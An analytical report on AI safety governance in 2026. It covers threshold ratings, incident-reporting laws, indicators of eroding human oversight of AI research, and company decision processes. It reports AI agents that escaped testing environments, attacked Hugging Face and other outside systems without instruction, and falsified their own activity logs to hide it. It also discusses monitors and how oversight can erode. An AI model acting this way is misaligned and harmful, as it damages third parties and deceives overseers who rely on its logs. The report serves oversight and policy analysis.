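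The case for Critical is weaker on zero-day exploits than on novel attacks. The agents found several zero-day flaws without human help, but a few break-ins hardly amount to exploits of every severity in "many" critical systems. Their attack comes closer to the description of a novel attack. They planned and carried out the whole attack, and nobody had given them even the high-level goal of attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its first disclosure that advanced models can find and exploit "novel attack paths" in real systems.

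OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not an especially well-defended target, because the agents started with publicly exposed login details. It could also point out that hundreds of agents worked together, while the framework rates individual models. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents achieved far more by pooling their work than any one of them might have alone. But a developer that tests only one copy of a model at a time will underestimate the danger if enough copies working together can do what one cannot.

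The attack does not prove that Internal Model 1 met every part of the definition. But OpenAI strengthened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical, and by that standard it is hard to see how Internal Model 1 could have remained at High after July. A new rating would have changed little for the model, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and restricted research access to it after the attack. The rating would have mattered more as evidence about OpenAI's testing, because it would have meant a model could reach Critical before anyone at the company knew.

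### Escapes during training and testing

Agents reached outside systems in several other cases in 2026. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta announced that their agents had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that Reuters later linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May.

This also happened to a government body. On July 28, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" by some of the agents under test. UK AISI had deliberately disabled some safety filters and given the agents access to the open internet, so they could act against outsiders without first breaking out of a sandbox.

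The OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI cases whose settings are public all took place during training or testing. A rule that requires safeguards only before release does not cover that stage. It would never have applied to Internal Model 1, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model.

Testing a model against a cyber threshold can also create the danger it is meant to measure. To find out how well a model can hack, testers tell it to hack and remove some of the protections that would normally stop it. If a developer waits for the results before adding strong safeguards, the test runs without them. It is safer to choose safeguards before the test, based on the strongest result the model could plausibly achieve. This takes more time and money than necessary if the model turns out to be weaker, but a developer can't add safeguards to a test that has already run.

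### Who has to report an escape

Once an agent has escaped, the law may require its developer to tell the authorities. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- death or injury because someone gained access to a model's weights, altered them or took them without authorisation;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
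- death or injury from loss of control of a model;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The last kind requires no harm, but it excludes deception in an evaluation that the developer designed to bring out that behaviour.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally.

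The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition but a shorter deadline. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. A developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it was not in effect during the July attack.

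The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), on general-purpose AI, sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm. A developer that follows it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which explicitly includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of storage. The five days start when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the chain of events and, eventually, an analysis of the root cause.

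The Code is voluntary, though, and *EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Three kinds of actual harm, or deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same | Serious incidents, including cyberattacks |
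| Who must be told | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
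| Deadline for the July attack, if covered | August 4 | July 23, had the law been in force | July 25 |
| Did the July attack count? | No, according to a state official | Same definition as California's | Probably |

The dates in the table count from July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

### Applying the rules to July

The attack did not kill or injure anyone, and no known estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so in California only the provision on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that provision in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, and concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report.

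Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deception, but nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exclusion for evaluations probably didn't apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking in a controlled environment and OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought an attack that caused limited financial harm and no injuries was too far removed from mass death or a billion dollars in damage.

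At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports 16 days later. According to Mission Local, the investigators found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. This finding makes it much easier to argue that the agents engaged in deception.

The case that the attack demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe also looks stronger than it did in July. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot". A developer could still reasonably argue that one contained attack doesn't demonstrate a materially higher risk, but the reports made that argument harder to defend.

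The EU's wording fits the attack far better because its examples include a cyberattack on another company. The wording applies most clearly to Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and less clearly to an internal research model. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report with the AI Office.

OpenAI told the public on July 21, before any of these deadlines would have passed. But Hugging Face had revealed the attack five days earlier, which would have made silence difficult. The German case better shows what a reporting duty could add, because the public learned of OpenAI's connection to it only months later, through journalists. Even with such a duty, a report in California or New York would go to officials, not the public. Both states exempt these reports from their public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymised summaries.

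A duty to report can spread knowledge of an escape, but it can't replace an alert, because the deadlines in all three sets of rules run from when a developer learns of the incident, not when it happens. OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents, so California's deadline would have fallen 24 days after the break-in. If the imaginary developer Marlow never noticed that its agent had escaped, it would never have to report anything.

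Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced hacking or biological abilities, or expose a failure of safety measures, even if no one was harmed. They argue that a report is currently compulsory only once officials know whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, which the report is meant to help them find out. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That concern is fair, because officials could miss a serious case among hundreds of trivial ones. But the reports SB 53 requires are only a few lines long, so California could ask for many more with little extra work for developers. OpenAI now wants a tougher law too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

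## Which indicators are meant to catch a slow erosion of control

Slow erosion of control may never produce a reportable incident, because no outsider suffers a break-in and every model may do exactly what its users ask. To notice the change, a developer has to measure what work its own staff hand over to models, what they still check and what they still understand.

### How people lose control of models that behave well

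Erosion of control can begin with sensible delegation. In a study reposted by OwnYourAI, Anthropic interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers about working with Claude and found that they often gave it tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to verify. But as a model improves, more of the work seems safe to hand over.

Humans then review a smaller share of the code, even if nobody decides to review less. Suppose 20 engineers at Marlow, the imaginary developer, can each read 50 code changes a week. While AI produces 1,000 changes a week, they read everything. If that output doubles every two months, it reaches 8,000 a week after six months, and the same engineers can read only one in eight. Marlow's managers would be tempted to let AI do the reviewing too. Human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80%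 of its own code*.

Skills and understanding fade next. The Anthropic staff reported practicing some of their skills less, which raised concerns that they would lose deeper expertise. They also increasingly took questions to Claude first, which may leave junior staff with less mentoring. An engineer who has never had to work out why a training run failed will find it hard to judge an AI system's explanation of the next failure.

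Finally, going back becomes harder. After a month, Marlow's engineers could catch up over a few long weekends. After two years, they would have to learn a codebase that no person wrote, while Marlow's rivals kept working at full speed.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation can widen this gap because faster work produces more to check and raises the stakes of each decision, while fewer people have the hands-on knowledge to check it.

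Automation can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously in ways that human employees would not accept. Chan and colleagues compare automation with programming languages. Programmers stopped writing most software in machine instructions, and the software still does roughly what they intend. So reading less of the work does not always mean losing control. The comparison is limited, though, because people can test a compiler (the program that translates their code into machine instructions) against known answers, which research questions rarely have.

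### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a whole society, arguing that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they could not run without people. Companies need workers, and customers who earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Culture depends on people to create it and pass it on.

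Suppose AI can do nearly all of this more cheaply. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human officials reacts more slowly than its rivals. Each replacement might make sense on its own. But a government that collects most of its taxes from a few automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as rulers with oil money have often been able to ignore theirs. People would still vote and own shares, but with less and less effect.

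Kulveit and colleagues add that these losses reinforce one another. Citizens can normally use the law to restrain companies. If automated companies also pay for election campaigns and produce most of the news, that remedy weakens just when people need it. The losses could become permanent even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

The argument is conceptual and depends heavily on the premise that AI will replace people almost everywhere. Earlier machines took over weaving and most farm work, and people moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. If people remain necessary for enough important work, they keep their bargaining power. The reply is that AI may also compete for the new jobs, which no earlier machine could do.

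Another objection is that well-behaved AI systems would protect people by warning them that they were losing influence and helping them organise. But a warning does not remove the competition, and a manager who understands that automation weakens workers everywhere may still face a rival that is automating this month. To make a difference, the systems would have to help people reach and enforce an agreement, which is a much larger task.

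Societies also support many people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners, which suggests that economic usefulness isn't the only source of influence. But pensioners have working relatives, and politicians need their votes. Nobody knows how well such protections would hold if almost everyone depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues have therefore described a plausible danger without showing how likely it is.

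The same thing could happen inside an AI company. Its managers need researchers, and a researcher who understands the work can object, refuse or resign. Chan and colleagues warn that if automation leaves far fewer researchers, a handful of people could make decisions about dangerous capabilities with few checks. But a company is much easier to measure than a society because it keeps records of who does what.

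### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic published some of those records in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the main levels:

- **AL0:** AI is not involved.
- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
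- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI works fully autonomously, from identifying a problem to deploying the solution.

The levels between AL0 and AL3 cover lighter assistance.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of contribution. Anthropic needed a list this detailed because, as Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* points out, the standard US database of occupations describes tasks too broadly to track the automation of AI research.

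By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, one level below "leads". If a better model moved most of those tasks up one level, the share Claude leads could more than triple without any task becoming fully autonomous.

Two values are not enough for a forecast. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

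#### Claude as the rater

An obvious weakness is that Claude models rate the work of Claude models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Even unintentional rating errors could distort the result. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, AI truly leads 200 and collaborates on 700. If the rater labels 10% of the collaborative tasks as AI-led and 5% of the AI-led tasks as collaborative, it will count 260 AI-led tasks, or 26%, when the true figure is 20%.

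The February result is some evidence against an error of this kind. If Claude was already collaborating on much of the work by then, a rater prone to it would have reported well over 1%. People could also check the ratings with little effort by rating a random sample of 400 tasks themselves, which would give an estimate accurate to within about four percentage points. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor metrics like this one.

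A more basic weakness is that AI changes which tasks people do. For that reason, a reader of Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure. If Marlow's staff use AI to run 1,000 experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, AI's share of the work rises, although people still do everything they did before.

How closely people supervise AI-led work matters most for erosion. Two teams could both be at AL4 even if one checks every result and the other only glances at a summary. The index therefore measures delegation but not the loss of review or understanding that may follow.

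Which tasks AI leads also matters. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that discussions of automation miss a potential turning point, when AI contributes to research on the algorithms for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training). An AI that led only this research might lead just a few percent of a company's tasks, but staff could lose their understanding of the work that matters most.

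### The share of code that AI writes

The share of code that AI writes is easier to measure. The Next Web reports that it had reached 80% at Anthropic by June 2026, when the company published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how AI was speeding up its development. Chan and colleagues cite 50% for new code at Google.

The two figures are hard to compare because companies may count code differently and neither measures how much of the code is valuable. One guess, in a post on Redwood Research's blog, is that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code.

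This indicator also has little room left to rise, which limits its use as a sign of erosion. Suppose AI writes 95% of Marlow's code both this year and next, but engineers go from specifying each change and reading the result to letting AI systems choose and approve the changes. People would have given up far more control, but the share of code written by AI would be the same.

### The share of AI work that people review

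The share of AI's work that a person reviews would be a more direct measure, but no developer is known to publish it. Anthropic's monitoring figures are a partial substitute. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. Of more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

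A separate system reads transcripts after the agents have acted. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that each week it flags roughly 100,000 for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach people. According to Business Today, the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. This process therefore sends about one in every one or two million transcripts to a person. Employees also read some of the work done by agents they supervise, so the total share that people review must be higher.

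The trend in the number of cases that reach people can be misleading. If Marlow has only enough staff to read 50 cases a week, the number will stay at 50 even if serious cases increase and staff read a smaller share of them. A low rate of blocked actions is also ambiguous. It could mean that agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitor rarely detects it.

Chan and colleagues propose several measures that would reveal more. A company could survey staff about AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a training run. It could record how researchers divide their time, or list what AI systems may do without human approval. It could also plant attempts at sabotage in its own research process and count how many its oversight systems catch.

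Chan and colleagues' most useful proposal for detecting erosion may be to check finished AI work for defects and group the results by how closely people had reviewed it. Suppose a company finds defects in 2% of the work its engineers reviewed and in 2.1% of similar work they didn't. Reviewing less has then done little harm. If the second figure is 8%, important mistakes are getting through because people no longer have time to read the work. Tracking only the share of work reviewed might not reveal this difference, since the share could be the same in both cases. But Chan and colleagues rate defect checking as the measure of oversight that would take companies the most effort.

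### Reliance on AI for safety research

A developer that uses AI to do its safety research relies on AI to assess whether AI is safe. No direct measure of this reliance is known. The closest is Anthropic's estimate that, in one week of July 2026, safety research received about 6% of the compute for all its AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research and development.

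If the AI-driven work is part of the total, these figures imply that safety research relies more on AI than other research does. For example, if Anthropic uses 100 units of compute, 20 of them for AI-driven work, safety gets six units, of which 2.4, or 40%, are AI-driven. Everything else gets 94 units, of which 17.6, or 19%, are AI-driven. Changing the assumed 20 units would change both percentages but keep their ratio at about two to one.

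This may only mean that capabilities research includes huge training runs, which use a lot of compute without an AI system directing them. Anthropic describes its estimates as conservative and notes that compute is an imperfect measure of safety work, some of which depends heavily on people. The figures also don't show who judges the results. A team that uses AI to run 1,000 safety tests but interprets the results itself is in a much stronger position than one that also has AI interpret them.

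| Indicator | Latest public value | Main weakness as a sign of erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude rates the tasks, and "leads" covers both close and careless supervision |
| Share of code that AI writes | 80% at Anthropic, June 2026 | It is already near its ceiling and does not show who reads or approves the code |
| Share of AI work that people review | Unknown; about 50 flagged cases a week reach people at Anthropic, August 2026 | Staff capacity can hold the number steady while the share falls |
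| Reliance on AI for safety research | Unknown; safety gets about 12% of compute for AI-driven research at Anthropic, July 2026 | It shows how much AI work goes to safety, not who judges the results |

### What the frameworks do with these indicators

None of these numbers would trigger a threshold in any of the three company frameworks. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes misalignment comes closest, but it does not quantify reliance and also requires that sabotage be plausible.

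Google's acceleration level depends on how people use a model, but it measures faster progress rather than less thorough review. Google's repeated assessments of high-risk internal use might detect a change in review, though again there is no set threshold. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement includes no limit on how much work researchers may hand over to a model and no minimum amount of that work they must check.

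At all three companies, the share of research that AI leads could double without requiring anyone to act. Any threshold for action would be somewhat arbitrary, and a single number would be easy to misread, but two indicators together would be harder to dismiss. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies should worry if AI's role in high-stakes decisions grows while defects in its work become more common. A framework could require an outside review when both happen.

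### Altman and Brockman's limit on superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different safeguard, which would limit the models themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared industry standards based on two principles. First, there should be limits on how intelligent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people, though these could rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. Second, developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

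They mainly argue that alignment is not enough for control, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned. Suppose Marlow's system recommends a new way to train models and supports it with a 4,000-page proof that nobody can follow. Even if the system is honest and aligned with the staff's goals, the staff can only accept or reject the proof on trust. If they asked for the wrong thing, they may never find out.

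People often control things they don't understand, with help from others who do. A patient who knows no anatomy can refuse an operation or ask another surgeon for a second opinion, and other surgeons have checked the first one's training. With a system far beyond human understanding, only another such system could give a second opinion. People would also struggle to establish that the system was perfectly aligned in the first place. In practice, that difficulty may be the stronger reason for a limit, because it applies even to someone who thinks a perfectly aligned system would be harmless.

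#### What perplexity measures

Altman and Brockman suggest setting the thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. On text it has not seen before, a model gives a probability *p* to each piece that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all the pieces, so a lower score is better. The right-hand column below converts Pachocki's scores into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next piece, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

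| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability of the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known | 50–51% |

Ten percentage points separate fluent conversation from new mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit at 0.70 would limit unknown abilities. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he has not set a first limit or a date.

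#### Its acknowledged limits

Perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and, as Pachocki concedes, doesn't directly correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses improvements from outside pretraining.

That omission is serious. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity scores on OpenAI's own graph barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. During those years, OpenAI's models went from writing short passages of code to working as agents. A limit based on perplexity alone would have reflected almost none of that change.

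Pachocki also acknowledges that text is partly unpredictable, so the score has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, GPT-3.5 would have been 0.39 above it and GPT-4 0.31 above it, about a fifth closer. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would also bring a model a fifth closer, although the score would fall by only a quarter as much. The same drop in score could therefore represent a larger gain in ability as models approach the floor.

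Perplexity also has no human reference point, although the proposed limit is "relative to people". Someone would have to decide which score means a model is too far above human ability, and that is hard to judge from how well it predicts text.

The condition for passing the first threshold is the part of the proposal most relevant to slow erosion. It would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do, because this has become harder as models have grown more capable. Pachocki suggests that developers should stay below the limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning. This would address one cause of people reviewing models' work less, but neither post gives a measure of monitorability. Even a perfectly monitorable model would not help if Marlow's staff had stopped monitoring it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar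 cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman also don't say who would verify compliance.

### Whether faster research reveals an erosion of control

A developer could argue that it doesn't need a separate threshold for gradual loss of control, because its thresholds for research acceleration are already a proxy. People hand over work because AI does it faster, so research progress should speed up as they lose control.

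Anthropic's experience partly supports this. Its progress began to accelerate around October 2025, but in February 2026 Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research. Someone watching only the rate of progress would have had a hint of growing delegation months before the index showed it, though only a hint, because METR thought other causes probably played a large role at first. Anthropic declared its threshold met only in November, by which time Claude had been leading a quarter of the work for at least two months.

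Progress can also accelerate without much delegation to AI. OpenAI's perplexity scores improved sharply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. A proxy based on speed alone would have given a false alarm. The thresholds set by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are better designed because they all require AI to have contributed to the speedup.

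The proxy fails in the more dangerous direction when companies deliberately slow down. Suppose Marlow and its rivals agree to keep progress at its normal rate. Marlow can still save money, so over two years it cuts its research staff from 400 to 60 and lets AI lead 85% of the work, up from 26%. Because the rate of progress never changes, none of Anthropic's acceleration test, OpenAI's speed test and Google's acceleration level would be met. The tests for full automation might eventually be met, but only once AI could also do the work of the last 60 people.

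Such agreements are becoming more plausible. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has proposed shared limits, Amodei has called for a coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic has delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. If slowing down works, the rate of progress will be a weaker indicator of who is doing the research.

Marlow could detect the change more directly with a yearly drill in which a team continued its research without AI for a week. Managers would record which work stopped, which results nobody could explain and how long the team took to recover. If recovery took two days one year and three weeks the next, Marlow would have evidence that going back to working without AI was becoming harder, even if its models and rate of progress had stayed the same.

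## Who declares a threshold crossed and what follows

If Marlow's drill showed that working without AI had become dangerously hard, somebody would still have to act on the result. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's own people decide whether its model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders may disagree in public, and Anthropic must sometimes ask for their views, but they can't overrule the decision.

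### The people who decide

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. They send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have decided. The Trust is a separate body that is supposed to hold Anthropic to its public mission.

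The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models are dangerous anyway. Any developer in a race could make that argument, so requiring extra approval for it is sensible. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

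The same two executives propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. They therefore influence both where a threshold lies and whether a model is judged to have reached it, and they have a commercial interest in that judgment. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The threshold for automated research serves as an early warning of recursive self-improvement.

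Anthropic's employees provide some check. At least 200 of them receive each Risk Report without redactions. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance did. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and senior management decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse management's decisions. Google leaves the decision to internal governance bodies, which judge whether the company's case for a model's safety is good enough.

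| Company | Main evidence | Who decides | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report by internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Compulsory for some Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | Test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | Senior management, subject to the board | Outside assessment of alignment, safeguards and monitoring since November 2026, but not of threshold decisions |
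| Google | Test results and a safety case | Internal governance bodies | No compulsory review known |

### When Anthropic must ask an outsider

Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if people who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. The Trust can also request a review of any report.

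This wording left some doubt after November. Zinner quotes Anthropic as basing its determination on future models, and the company did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold. If no current model is highly capable, the rule might not apply to the next Risk Report. But Anthropic's separate plan for what to do at the threshold also includes external review, and does not make that review depend on redactions or a particular model. Anthropic's policy allows at most six months between Risk Reports, so the next is due by February 2027 and should show which reading the company follows.

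A reviewer must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. The Trust approves the choice. The reviewer receives a version with almost no redactions and has 30 days to publish comments. The comments can dispute the evidence, the reasoning or the conclusions, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and object that redactions hide something important. Anthropic can stop a reviewer from revealing confidential information but not from criticising the company.

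The criticism may come after the executives have made their decision, though. Anthropic can wait a week after sending the report to its board before sending it to the reviewer, so the public might not see an objection until 37 days after the board received the report. Anthropic says it will try to complete reviews earlier.

Suppose a reviewer tells Marlow that its model crossed the threshold two months ago. Marlow's executives could publish a polite reply and change nothing, but the reviewer can make that choice embarrassing. METR's November review of Anthropic may have put this kind of pressure on the company, which declared its threshold met five days later. But Anthropic had already told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, so METR's influence is hard to judge.

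### What a declaration obliges Anthropic to do

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do as a company and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. The plan for automated research has five parts:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from people or AI systems;
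- assess Claude's alignment systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them;
- publish the results in Risk Reports, with external review.

The recommendations are much harder to meet. A developer should make a strong argument that even users or thieves backed by a leading state could not use its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It should show the same for malicious insiders, including its chief executive. It should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards alone.

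The plan mostly obliges Anthropic to do certain work, whereas the recommendations describe how safe the result should be. Marlow could satisfy the plan's first item by completing an excellent security research project, even if a foreign intelligence service could still steal its models. Anthropic's Risk Reports must discuss whether it meets the recommendations, so any shortfall should at least become public.

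#### Promises that depend on competitors

In Appendix A of its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as necessary in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. As long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before going ahead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' protection.

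Suppose Marlow has made the same promises and is level with two rivals. If both rivals have excellent safeguards, Marlow must delay until its own are as good. If one of them is careless, neither promise applies, even though the danger is greater. The promises are therefore strongest when the rest of the industry is far behind or behaving well.

Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. "Strong evidence" about OpenAI's and Google's models and safeguards is hard to get because no outsider has published an investigation of either company as detailed as METR's investigation of Anthropic. A third promise is to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it would cost no more. Keeping that promise may not involve any delay.

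#### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied a pause whenever the company could not keep risks at an acceptable level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, explains that each level of capability required certain safeguards, and that Anthropic would stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

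A footnote in the later versions qualified that promise by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund argue that version 3.0 still changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and could relax them if others did not match them. It now starts with more modest safeguards and adds stronger ones if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

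The old policy set a separate, higher threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, which Anthropic had interpreted as two years of progress in one. If that policy had still applied, declaring a similar threshold met would have implied a pause unless Anthropic had adequate safeguards or used the policy's footnote. Under the 2026 policy, November's determination led to a plan of work and more reporting.

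Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change, but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, particularly for models that only Anthropic's staff use. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering similar transparency.

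### What OpenAI and Google require

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further work until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

The word "specified" is open to interpretation. Suppose Marlow's engineers describe the necessary safeguards in a week but need three months to build them. The halt could end after that week, although Marlow would still have to protect the model during any further development. The safeguards would probably have to exist for at least the riskiest work, so the company could restart that work piece by piece.

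When a model reaches one of Google's Critical Capability Levels, the company must make a safety case, which an internal governance body must accept before general release. For models that reach the research levels, Google also reviews large-scale internal use. The framework exempts further development from some of its requirements. This exemption makes it easier for staff to improve a model and its safeguards together, but provides less protection if an agent escapes during training.

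| Declaration | What the company must do | Must development stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Carry out its own plan and report how far it falls short of its recommendations | Only if one of its competitor-dependent promises requires a delay |
| OpenAI, High | Have safeguards before release and, for cybersecurity, before large-scale internal use | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | Have safeguards during development too | Yes, until it has specified adequate safeguards |
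| Google, critical level | Make a safety case that a governance body accepts | Not automatically, and some requirements do not apply to further development |

### What Anthropic did after its determination

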